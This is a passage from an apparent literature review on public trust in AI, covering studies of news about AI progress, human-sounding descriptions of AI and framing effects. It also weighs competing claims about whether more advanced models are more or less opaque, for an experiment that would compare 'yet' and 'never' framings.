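Other experiments address the question less directly. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) surveyed 1,491 Americans to study the effect of news about AI progress. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) is about descriptions that make technical systems sound human, which need not imply anything about whether people will ever understand those systems.

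Researchers in this area also start from assumptions about opacity. *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) opens with the claim that AI systems grow more opaque as they become more advanced, whereas Cammarata believes that better models are easier to interpret. An experiment comparing the effects of "yet" and "never" would have to leave both claims out of the background given to all participants.
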